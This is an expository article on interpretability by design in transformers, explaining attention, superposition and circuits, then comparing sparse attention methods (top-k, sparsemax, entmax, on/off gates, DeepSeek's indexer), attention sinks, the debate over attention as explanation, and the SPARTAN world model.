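# Sparse attention and codebook representations as routes to interpretable transformers

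## How attention works and why its insides are hard to read

The transformer is the neural-network architecture behind most current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until these predictions are good. No programmer writes the rules for the predictions, and training doesn't produce a description of how the network makes them. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out that description from the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes for a given input.

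Most of this work is post hoc, meaning researchers take a finished model and try to untangle it. Some researchers instead change the model so that training can only produce something easier to follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this interpretability by design in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Two such changes are sparse attention, which lets each token read from only a few others, and codebooks, which require every activation to be a sum of a few entries from a learned list. Both address specific difficulties in reading an ordinary transformer.

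### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons that processes each position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector already there:

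$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, and that does no processing itself. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into scores for the next token.

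Each block adds its output to the residual stream, which helps the analyst because a token's final vector is its starting vector plus everything the blocks contributed. The individual numbers in that vector are harder to interpret. If the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that touches it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason for the 212th number to represent anything in particular. The stream is also crowded, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions have already written to it.

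### One attention head, step by step

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream. A single head does the following at position $i$, whose vector is $x_i$:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and multiplies the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by another to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
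2. It scores each position by how well key and query match: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, using the softmax function: $A_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}) / \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})$.
4. It computes a value for each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and takes the weighted sum $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
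5. It multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. It divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because long vectors tend to have large dot products, which, the paper suggests, may push softmax into a range where training has little effect. The query and key matrices determine where a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it passes on.

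Each pair of positions that a head connects is an attention edge, and softmax never removes one, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the lowest score drops to −20, its weight only shrinks to about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. A computer will round a small enough weight down to zero, but training does not optimize for this. The only other exact zeros come from the mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones, and that mask is the same for every text. On a text of 1,000 tokens, one head therefore has 500,500 edges, and a modest model with 144 heads has about 72 million.

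Discarding all the edges with small attention weights and reading the rest can miss important computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced how a small transformer trained on Python code keeps count of nested lists. One head spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole context, averages a signal that marks opening brackets, and writes the average to the residual stream, where its size encodes the depth of nesting. No single edge in that head matters, so a threshold on weight would delete the computation. Conversely, large weights can overstate an edge's importance. Elhage and colleagues note that heads with nothing to match often attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so a heavy edge moves very little information.

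*Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention* (2023) treats scoring positions and rescaling those scores into weights as two separate functions. A remedy could therefore change only the rescaling. Sparsemax and top-k attention keep the scores but replace softmax, which doesn't produce exact zeros, with a rule that does.

### Features, neurons and superposition

Knowing which positions a head reads from does not tell us what it reads. Researchers describe the content of activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "inside a quotation". It would be convenient if each feature had its own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice". A neuron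 that responds to only one feature is monosemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons or dimensions. For example, a model can store three features in two dimensions by giving them the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, each 120 degrees from the other two. It stores a set of features by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero, as the common ReLU activation function does.

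| Active features | Stored vector | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| The first alone | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly, two active together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. Neither coordinate can be interpreted on its own, because the horizontal one responds to all three features and the vertical one to two of them.

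In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Without a ReLU, the networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions. With a ReLU, they began to store extra features as the features became rarer, starting with the less important ones. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangle.

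Penalizing the size of the hidden activations during training can also remove superposition in these toy networks, but it raises the loss (more prediction error). The penalty works partly by making the network drop features below some threshold of importance, so the network represents fewer features.

It is less certain how far this applies to large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition in these models is still a hypothesis, and that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has room for every feature. But they treat superposition as something that the usual architectures permit and other architectures could restrict, which is the idea behind interpretability by design.

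### Circuits and how researchers test them

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The standard example in transformers is the induction head, which *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) characterises as a match-and-copy operation. Suppose the name "Vera Molnar" occurs early in a text and "Vera" appears again later. In an early layer, a head at each position reads the previous token and records its identity in the stream, so the position of "Molnar" now carries the information that "Vera" precedes it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Vera" forms a query that matches keys carrying that information. It therefore attends to "Molnar", and its value and output matrices raise the probability of "Molnar" as the next token.

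A picture of the induction head's attention would show a strong edge from the second "Vera" to "Molnar". That is correct and useful, but it doesn't show the reason for the edge, which lies in a different head in a different layer. Elhage and colleagues conclude that an attention pattern is easy to interpret when a head acts alone, but can mislead when heads build on one another's output. To check their account of the mechanism, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated several times, so that knowing which words usually follow which would not help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions.

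Stronger tests intervene in the computation. In ablation, researchers remove a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, then measure how much worse the model does. In activation patching, they replace the component's activation with one from another input. For example, two snippets of code might differ only in whether a string opens with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers run the model on the double-quote snippet and store the activations, then run it on the single-quote snippet with one stored activation swapped in. If the model now closes the string with a double mark, that component carries the type of quotation mark. Gao and colleagues used patching this way to check their verbal descriptions of individual neurons and channels.

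A whole circuit should be both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour it explains. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour collapses when only the circuit is ablated. Both bear on the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the model it is meant to explain. Necessity is harder than sufficiency to judge component by component, because two heads can do the same job, and ablating only one of them then changes little.

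The evidence is also weaker for larger models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) analysed 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads to study whether induction heads account for most of in-context learning, a model's growing accuracy as it gets further into a text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but had only correlations for large models.

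### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The main post hoc method for dealing with superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the activations of a trained model. It encodes each activation vector $h$ as a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds $h$ as $Dz$, a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary $D$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in $z$.

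A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it uses a few active entries to predict a block's output from its input. The block is usually an MLP. A transcoder can therefore replace the block's computation, whereas an SAE only redescribes the result. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to later layers.

Neither tool, in this form, explains attention edges. Barez and colleagues note that analyses with cross-layer transcoders hold the attention patterns fixed as the original model computed them, so they describe what flows along the edges but not why the edges are there.

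### Training through a discrete choice

An SAE is meant to have a low L0, the number of non-zero entries, but it is trained with a size penalty as a substitute because training relies on gradients. Training calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves the weights accordingly. Counts and on/off choices change only in jumps. For example, suppose a gate outputs 1 if a learned number $\tau$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Moving $\tau$ from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero and training does not change $\tau$.

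The straight-through estimator keeps the hard gate when the model computes its output, but calculates the gradient as though the gate were a smooth function. In the simplest version, that function returns $\tau$ unchanged. If closing the gate would reduce the loss, training now lowers $\tau$ until it crosses zero and the gate closes. Gao and colleagues use a similar method to learn which parts of a model belong to a circuit, replacing the missing gradient with the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. The straight-through gradient can point the wrong way because it belongs to a function the model does not compute.

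The Gumbel-softmax trick handles a random choice among $n$ options with probabilities $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$. For each option, draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. The option with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$ is then an exact random draw from those probabilities. Picking the largest is still a discrete step, so the trick replaces it with a softmax:

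$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/t)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/t)}$$

At a high temperature $t$, the result is a blend of the options. As $t$ approaches zero, the result approaches 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Because the blend varies smoothly with the probabilities, gradients can pass through it, though they become erratic when $t$ is very low. A model trained on blends may also behave differently when it has to pick a single option. A common compromise is to use only the chosen option for the output and the blend for the gradient.

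### The argument for transparency by constraint

A designer can constrain a transformer's attention edges, its activations, its weights, or the set of states a layer may take. Limiting attention edges restricts which positions a head reads from on a given text. Limiting activations restricts how many entries of a vector are non-zero on a given input. Limiting weights removes connections for all inputs. These three constraints all reduce L0, the number of non-zero values. Limiting the set of states makes a layer's output discrete. For example, a layer that must output one of 1,000 learned vectors has 1,000 possible states at each position, which a person could list, even if each vector is full of non-zero numbers.

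The case for expecting a readable model from any of these rests on four premises:

1. Fewer active parts make smaller circuits.
2. A part that training pushes to be active only rarely comes to mean one thing.
3. The constrained model still does the task.
4. Nothing important moves to where the constraint does not reach.

If all four claims hold, reading the small circuit means reading the actual mechanism of a model worth explaining. Each claim is empirical and can fail even if the others hold.

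Gao and colleagues provide direct evidence of how constraining weights affects circuit size. They compared sparse and dense models of equal overall accuracy on simple Python tasks and found circuits roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse ones. They treat size as only a proxy for interpretability, and checked it by working through three circuits by hand, which took about a researcher-day each.

The premise about meaning is doubtful, because two rare features can share a neuron that is still active only rarely. In the toy networks, the rare features were the ones that ended up sharing. Pressure towards rare use can separate features only if the model has enough parts for all of them or gives some features up, and giving features up supports the second premise by weakening the third. In the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, some but not all of the parts they examined had a single meaning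 across the training data, and greater sparsity at a fixed model size reduced capability.

The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook, because a constraint always looks successful where it applies. A model with few attention edges can send more information along each one. A head commonly carries a vector of 64 or 128 numbers, which leaves ample room for superposition, and sparse attention doesn't constrain the MLPs. Even the weight-sparse models constrain only what each part reads from and writes to the residual stream, not the stream itself. Gao and colleagues measured the stream separately and found that its activations had also become sparser. If they had become denser, the small circuits would have been much weaker evidence that the model was readable.

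## Sparse attention: making attention weights exactly zero

Softmax gives every visible position a positive weight, so a head can reduce a token's influence but not remove it. Three methods produce exact zeros: limiting which positions enter the softmax, replacing softmax with another function, or multiplying the softmax output by gates that are either 0 or 1. All three keep the queries, keys and values of ordinary attention. They differ in what determines which weights are zero, and so in how much a reader can learn from a zero.

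### Fixed patterns and top-k selection

The simplest approach gives each position a preset list of positions to read from, regardless of the text's content, and applies softmax only within that list. Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) did this in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*. In their strided pattern, one head reads the previous $l$ positions and another reads every $l$-th position, with $l$ close to the square root of the sequence length. In a sequence of 10,000 tokens with $l = 100$, the last position reads about 200 positions instead of 10,000.

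The strided pattern suits images, where stepping back by one row's length reaches the pixel directly above. It could fail on text, because relevant words don't sit at regular distances. For text, Child and colleagues divided the sequence into blocks, with one head attending within the current block and another attending only to the last few positions of each earlier block, such as the last 8 of every 128. These positions must carry a summary of their block for everything that comes later.

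Child and colleagues chose these lists so that information could still travel from any position to any later one through intermediate positions. One token can therefore influence another even where the pattern has a zero between them. The designer also set the pattern before training, so it doesn't show what the model has learned. In a 128-layer image model with ordinary attention, the same researchers found that most layers attended sparsely on most images. However, some layers had patterns that changed with the image, and a preset mask would have disrupted them.

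Top-k selection depends on content. For each query, it keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring positions and applies softmax to them. With $k = 1$, it becomes a form of hard attention.

### Sparsemax and entmax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement for softmax that needs no preset $k$. Given a list of scores $z$, sparsemax returns the closest list of weights, in straight-line distance, among all those that are non-negative and sum to one:

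$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ stands for the set of all such lists. The solution subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$p_i = \max(0,\; z_i - \tau), \qquad \tau = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} z_j - 1}{|S|}$$

The set $S$ contains the positions that keep a non-zero weight. Finding it requires sorting the scores from highest to lowest, with $z_{(k)}$ denoting the $k$-th highest. $S$ is then the first $k$ positions in that order, for the largest $k$ at which $1 + k z_{(k)}$ exceeds the sum of the top $k$ scores.

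For the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. The sparsemax test passes at $k = 1$ ($2 > 1$) and $k = 2$ ($2.6 > 1.8$) but fails at $k = 3$ ($1.3 < 1.9$). Sparsemax therefore keeps two positions, with a threshold of $(1.8 - 1)/2 = 0.4$ and weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

The number of zeros depends on the gaps between scores. If the top score exceeds every other score by at least 1, it gets all the weight, and if all the scores are equal, each gets the same weight. Because the model learns the scores, training can make the gaps small enough that no weight is zero. For example, dividing the three scores above by ten gives weights of 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28.

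Sparsemax changes smoothly enough that training needs no straight-through estimator. In the example, raising the top score by 0.01 raises its weight by 0.005 and lowers the second weight by the same amount. The third score has no effect, so it receives no gradient. Training on that text therefore doesn't show whether ignoring the third position was a mistake. The position gets a nonzero weight again only if other changes to the model happen to raise its score above the threshold.

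Martins and Astudillo tried sparsemax in a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence word by word and updates a running state. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, using a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Test accuracy was 82.2% with sparsemax, 82.1% with softmax and 81.0% without attention. In one example, the network compared "Two black dogs are frolicking around the grass together" with a sentence about dogs swimming in a lake, and only "frolicking", "grass" and "together" received any weight. Martins and Astudillo based their claim that such selections are more interpretable on four examples, and did not test whether the network relied on the selected words.

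Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, moved from one attention mechanism to a whole transformer. They used entmax, a family of functions with an exponent $\alpha$ that controls sparsity:

$$p_i = \big[\max(0,\; (\alpha - 1) z_i - \tau)\big]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is again the value that makes the weights sum to one. At $\alpha = 2$ the formula gives sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches softmax. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the three example scores give weights of 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08, and the lowest score would have to fall to about −0.51 before its weight reached zero. Correia and colleagues derived the gradient with respect to $\alpha$, so each attention head could learn its own value between 1 and 2.

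Correia and colleagues trained translation models with six layers and eight heads per attention block on four datasets of 200,000 to 4.5 million sentence pairs. The models with a learned exponent scored 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than the softmax models on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. On the largest dataset, the heads that process the source sentence separated into a very sparse group and a fairly dense one. The researchers took this as a hint that making every head sparse may be a bad idea.

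Some heads were clearer than their softmax counterparts. One head joined the pieces of words that the tokenizer had split, and scored 89.8% on a measure of how much attention stays within the word, while no softmax head exceeded 80%. For other heads the gain was small. Heads that attend to the previous token gave it a median weight of 95.9%, compared with 93.5% under softmax. A head that links question words to the question mark learned $\alpha = 1.05$, which is almost softmax, and the softmax model had a nearly identical head. Much of what the researchers could interpret in the sparse model was therefore already interpretable in the softmax model.

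### On/off gates

A gate separates the decision to read from the amount read. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, multiply each softmax weight by a gate that opens with a probability computed from the query and key, and train the model to keep few gates open. For the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the different rules give these weights:

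| Rule | Weights | What determines the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | There are none |
| Fixed pattern that omits the second position | 0.71, 0, 0.29 | Place in the sequence |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | Rank of the score |
| Sparsemax | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | Gaps between scores |
| Entmax with α = 1.5 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.08 | Gaps between scores, but wider ones |
| Gates, with the third closed | 0.45, 0.37, 0 | A separate choice for each edge |

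Only the gated weights sum to less than one, and with every gate closed the head reads nothing at all.

### Sparsity for speed and sparsity for reading

Developers mostly use sparse attention to save computation. Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparsity meant to make attention easier to interpret doesn't necessarily save computation. Entmax still computes every score and then finds a threshold, and Correia and colleagues' adaptive models trained at 75% of the speed of softmax models.

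DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes a large-scale use of top-k selection in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Before the main attention runs, a small component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The indexer has several small heads. Each head $j$ computes a short query $q_{t,j}$ and a weight $w_{t,j}$ from the current token, and compares the query with a short key $k_s$ that all the indexer heads share. These queries and keys come from different projections than the main attention uses (*AttentionIndex*, 2026). The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison takes little compute.

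DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model in two stages. For 1,000 steps, it froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to predict the main attention weights, summed over all heads. It then turned on the selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, on 943.7 billion tokens. During this stage, it still trained the indexer only to match the main attention and the main model only to predict the next token. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance compared with the dense predecessor.

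This training does not reward the main model for relying on fewer tokens. At the end of a text of 128K (131,072) tokens, each head attends to only 1.6% of the available tokens, which saves a great deal of computation. But a person trying to follow that head still faces 2,048 edges for the last token alone, and about 266 million for the whole text. On a text of 1,000 tokens, the selection removes none of the head's 500,500 edges.

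A smaller $k$ would not fix this, because different heads need different numbers of edges. A head that copies the previous token needs only one, so with $k = 50$ the other 49 are unnecessary. The bracket-counting head that Gao and colleagues traced averages over the entire context, so a limit of 50 would remove most of its input. Draye and colleagues reject top-k for interpretability mainly because it gives every query the same number of edges. In their sparse version of GPT-2, most queries in a typical head attend to no tokens, which top-k cannot produce even with $k = 1$.

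In DeepSeek's design, all the heads in a layer share one selection of tokens, so a researcher can't tell from the selection which head uses which token. To explain why the model selected a token, the researcher would also have to interpret the indexer.

DeepSeek's newer models select among merged groups of tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, and each query reads only the top-scoring entries. The compression is fourfold, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. These layers alternate with others that compress far more heavily. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's personal site, gives a selection of 1,024 entries per query for the larger version. For the smaller version, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) lists 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that read a cache compressed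 128 to 1. The successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses a fixed window over recent tokens in its first two layers and a revised form of compressed sparse attention in the other 38.

An edge in a compressed layer leads to an entry that merges several tokens, so readers cannot tell from it which of those tokens the head used. These changes reduce the compute needed to process long texts but make the attention pattern less informative.

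### Attention sinks

Weights from softmax, top-k, sparsemax and entmax always sum to one. A head that attends to opening brackets must therefore assign its full weight to other tokens when the text contains no brackets. In trained transformers, much of this spare weight goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in one model the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer.

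The first token is a natural choice because every later position can attend to it. It also attends to no other token, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, so later text cannot change its vector.

The first token's value vector is usually close to zero. If it is exactly zero, the output at position $i$ is

$$r_i = (1 - A_{i1}) \sum_{j \ge 2} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, v_j$$

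where $A_{i1}$ is the weight on the first token and $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to one. A head with 90% of its weight on the sink passes on its remaining information at a tenth of the strength. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore describes the sink as an implicit gate, which lets a head switch itself off even though its weights must sum to one.

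*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) presents a proof and an experiment on a task in which the model has to respond only at a trigger token. A single softmax head learned to put almost all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. A second model used ReLU instead of softmax, so its weights didn't have to sum to one. It solved the task about as well, and its weight on the first token stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes attention sinks, at least on a task where a head is usually idle.

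Exact zeros can make an attention sink look more meaningful than it is. If an idle sparsemax head scores the first token at least 1 above every other token, its attention pattern is a single edge with a weight of 1. A head that copies information from the first token can have the same pattern, so a reader has to check the value vector to tell the two heads apart.

Selecting fewer positions doesn't remove sinks either. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), many heads gave the first token a noticeable share of attention even though nothing forced the selector to include it. The developers tried adding a learned dummy option to each head's softmax to absorb spare weight. This worked in some heads, but others kept using the first token, and the developers left the option out of the final model.

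Gating the head's output works better. *What Broke & Why* reports that in the model with 46.7% of attention on the first token, the share fell to 4.8% after training with a gate that multiplies each component of the output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The method comes from Qiu and colleagues (2025), according to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026). The average factor was about 0.12, so the gates suppressed most of the heads' output. The on/off gates of Draye and colleagues also let a head read nothing, so it has less need for a sink.

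### Does attention explain an output?

Even if a text classifier has no sink and puts all its attention on three words, it may not have based its decision on those words. Researchers were already disputing in 2019 whether ordinary attention weights show which words a model relied on.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights in recurrent text classifiers often agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's vector. They could also find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. If moving a classifier's attention from "brilliant" to "and" doesn't change its verdict on a film review, the original weight on "brilliant" seems a poor explanation of that verdict.

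Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. Jain and Wallace had substituted alternative weights into a trained network that might never produce those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fairer test would train a complete model to attend differently and check whether it still performed well. They also rejected the assumption that an explanation has to be the only possible one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarizes this position as "attention is an explanation, not the explanation."

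According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to the original claim by arguing that much of the dispute depends on what an explanation is supposed to do. If an explanation has to identify the only words that could have produced the verdict, finding other attention weights that give the same verdict refutes it, but if it only has to describe how this model reached the verdict, a possible alternative is much weaker evidence against it.

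Weak agreement between attention weights and other measures of importance is harder to dismiss, although those measures can be wrong too. Serrano and Smith (2019) removed words from the input and measured how quickly the decision changed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), a ranking that combined attention weights with their gradients predicted the important words better than the weights alone. Bastings and Filippova (2020), cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), asked why anyone should try to make attention a better explanation when saliency measures already score the inputs directly.

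### Meister and colleagues' test of sparse attention

Correia and colleagues suggested that sparse attention might ease these problems, but they studied what heads do and did not try to explain individual predictions. Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested the idea directly in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021).

Their main objection is that attention usually ranges over internal vectors, which needn't correspond to the words at the same positions. After a network processes "not good", its vector at "good" may also contain information about "not". A head that attends only to the position of "good" could then be using both words, and making the attention pattern sparser doesn't separate them.

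The experiments used two sentiment datasets, IMDb and SST, and a topic dataset, 20News. On each, Meister and colleagues trained a two-directional recurrent network (BiLSTM) and a small transformer with two layers and one head per layer. They measured importance from gradients and by leaving out one word at a time. They then calculated how well the ranking of positions by attention matched the ranking by importance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no association. With the gradient measure, the averages changed as follows when they replaced softmax with sparsemax:

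| Model and dataset | Agreement with words | Agreement with internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20News | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 |

Sparse attention indicates well which internal vectors matter. This is partly automatic, because the output depends on these vectors only through attention, so a vector with zero weight also has zero gradient. Attention agrees less well with the importance of the input words in every case. Making attention sparse reduced this agreement for all three transformers, but clearly increased it for one recurrent network and barely changed it for another. The leave-one-out measure, though, showed no general decline for the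 transformers.

Meister and colleagues also measured how widely each internal vector draws on the input words, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, so the vectors were far from representing single words, which supports their main objection. They also suggest that sparse attention may encourage more mixing, but in five of the six comparisons the vectors drew on slightly fewer words with sparsemax than with softmax.

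Meister and colleagues varied attention sparsity and measured how evenly influence on the output was spread over the input words. They write that greater sparsity spread the influence more widely. But the correlations they report between sparsity and spread are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which would mean that influence became more concentrated. Either the signs or their interpretation must be wrong.

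Meister and colleagues also repeated the two kinds of adversarial experiment from the 2019 dispute. When they forced a trained IMDb transformer to attend differently and kept its other parameters fixed, accuracy fell from 89% to 71%. This suggests that a trained network does depend on its attention weights, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter. When they trained a new model to attend differently from the start, it reached 87%. They infer that the new model had distributed its information differently across its internal vectors, and they suspect that encouraging sparse attention has a similar effect.

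The study gives good reason not to treat a sparse attention pattern as a list of important words. Its evidence that sparsity makes attention less interpretable is much weaker. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the authors accept that gradient measures are not a ground truth. They also cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity made attention more useful for explaining predictions.

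### Edges as parts of a circuit

Circuit researchers treat an attention edge as a component to intervene on, not as a score for an input word. Draye and colleagues apply activation patching to heads and single edges and rank them by how much each one affects the model's preference for the correct answer. They then look for the smallest top-ranked set that preserves at least 90% of that preference.

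This avoids the assumption that Meister and colleagues criticised. The vector at "good" can contain information about "not", and an experiment can still test whether the head needs that vector. Weak correlation with a gradient measure also matters less, because the intervention measures the effect directly. It matters little that other attention weights could give the same output, since the experiment concerns the weights that this model computed.

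Exact zeros make this kind of analysis easier. If an edge has a weight of zero, no information passes along it on that input, so a researcher can leave it out without testing it. That isn't safe for weights that are small but nonzero, like those of the bracket-counting head.

A circuit of edges still doesn't show what its vectors contain or why a head opened an edge. Barez and colleagues say the benefit of training for sparse attention is more interpretable attention patterns. But to find out which words affected the output, a researcher has to trace the edges back through earlier layers, where information may have reached a position by several indirect routes.

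The concern about redistribution also remains, because an intervention can show that a sparse model relies on a particular edge but not that the original model worked the same way. Meister and colleagues' retrained transformer came within two percentage points of the original's accuracy while attending to different positions, so similar performance doesn't establish that two models use the same mechanism.

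## Training a finished language model to use few attention connections

Draye and colleagues add their on/off gates to an already trained language model, then train it further, rewarding it for closing gates as long as its predictions stay about as good as before. The first version of their paper, from December 2025, covered models of up to 1 billion parameters, and a 2026 revision reached 7 billion. They took the method from a much smaller transformer that predicts how objects move. In that setting, unlike in language, researchers can check the learned edges against the true ones.

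### SPARTAN, a model with a known answer

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) builds one from a transformer whose tokens represent objects instead of words. An attention edge means that one object's next state depends on another object's current state. The correct set of edges changes from moment to moment. For example, two billiard balls on opposite sides of a table don't affect each other, but just before a collision each ball's next position depends on the other.

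Training with ordinary attention does not push a model to find this set. If only one object affects the ball, a softmax transformer can predict the ball correctly as long as it gives that object some weight, and training does not stop it from giving more weight to irrelevant objects. Discarding the small weights may then remove the true cause and keep a false one. Lei and colleagues therefore made each edge either open or closed and penalised the model for open ones.

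They tested the result on a version of the video game Pong with altered physics, on CREATE, a simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, and on recorded traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The number of wrong edges below includes both missing and extra edges, averaged over scenes. Prediction errors are in different units for each domain.

| Domain | Prediction error, SPARTAN | Prediction error, ordinary transformer | Wrong edges, SPARTAN | Wrong edges, ordinary transformer |
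|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| CREATE | 246.6 | 265.5 | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 6.84 | 10.6 |

The comparison favours the ordinary transformer, because Lei and colleagues chose the threshold for its attention weights that came closest to the correct answer. The traffic result is weaker evidence than the other two because it relies on human judgements of which vehicles matter, which the researchers call subjective. When they removed vehicles judged irrelevant from the traffic scenes, the ordinary transformer's prediction error changed by 32.8% on average and SPARTAN's by less than 22%, so SPARTAN depended less on those vehicles.

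SPARTAN also adapted quickly when the physics changed. Lei and colleagues gave each altered environment its own token, and the model learned which objects should attend to it. To adapt the model to a new environment, they adjusted only this token, using five recorded sequences. After adaptation, SPARTAN had a lower error than the ordinary transformer, even for combinations of changes that were not in the training data.

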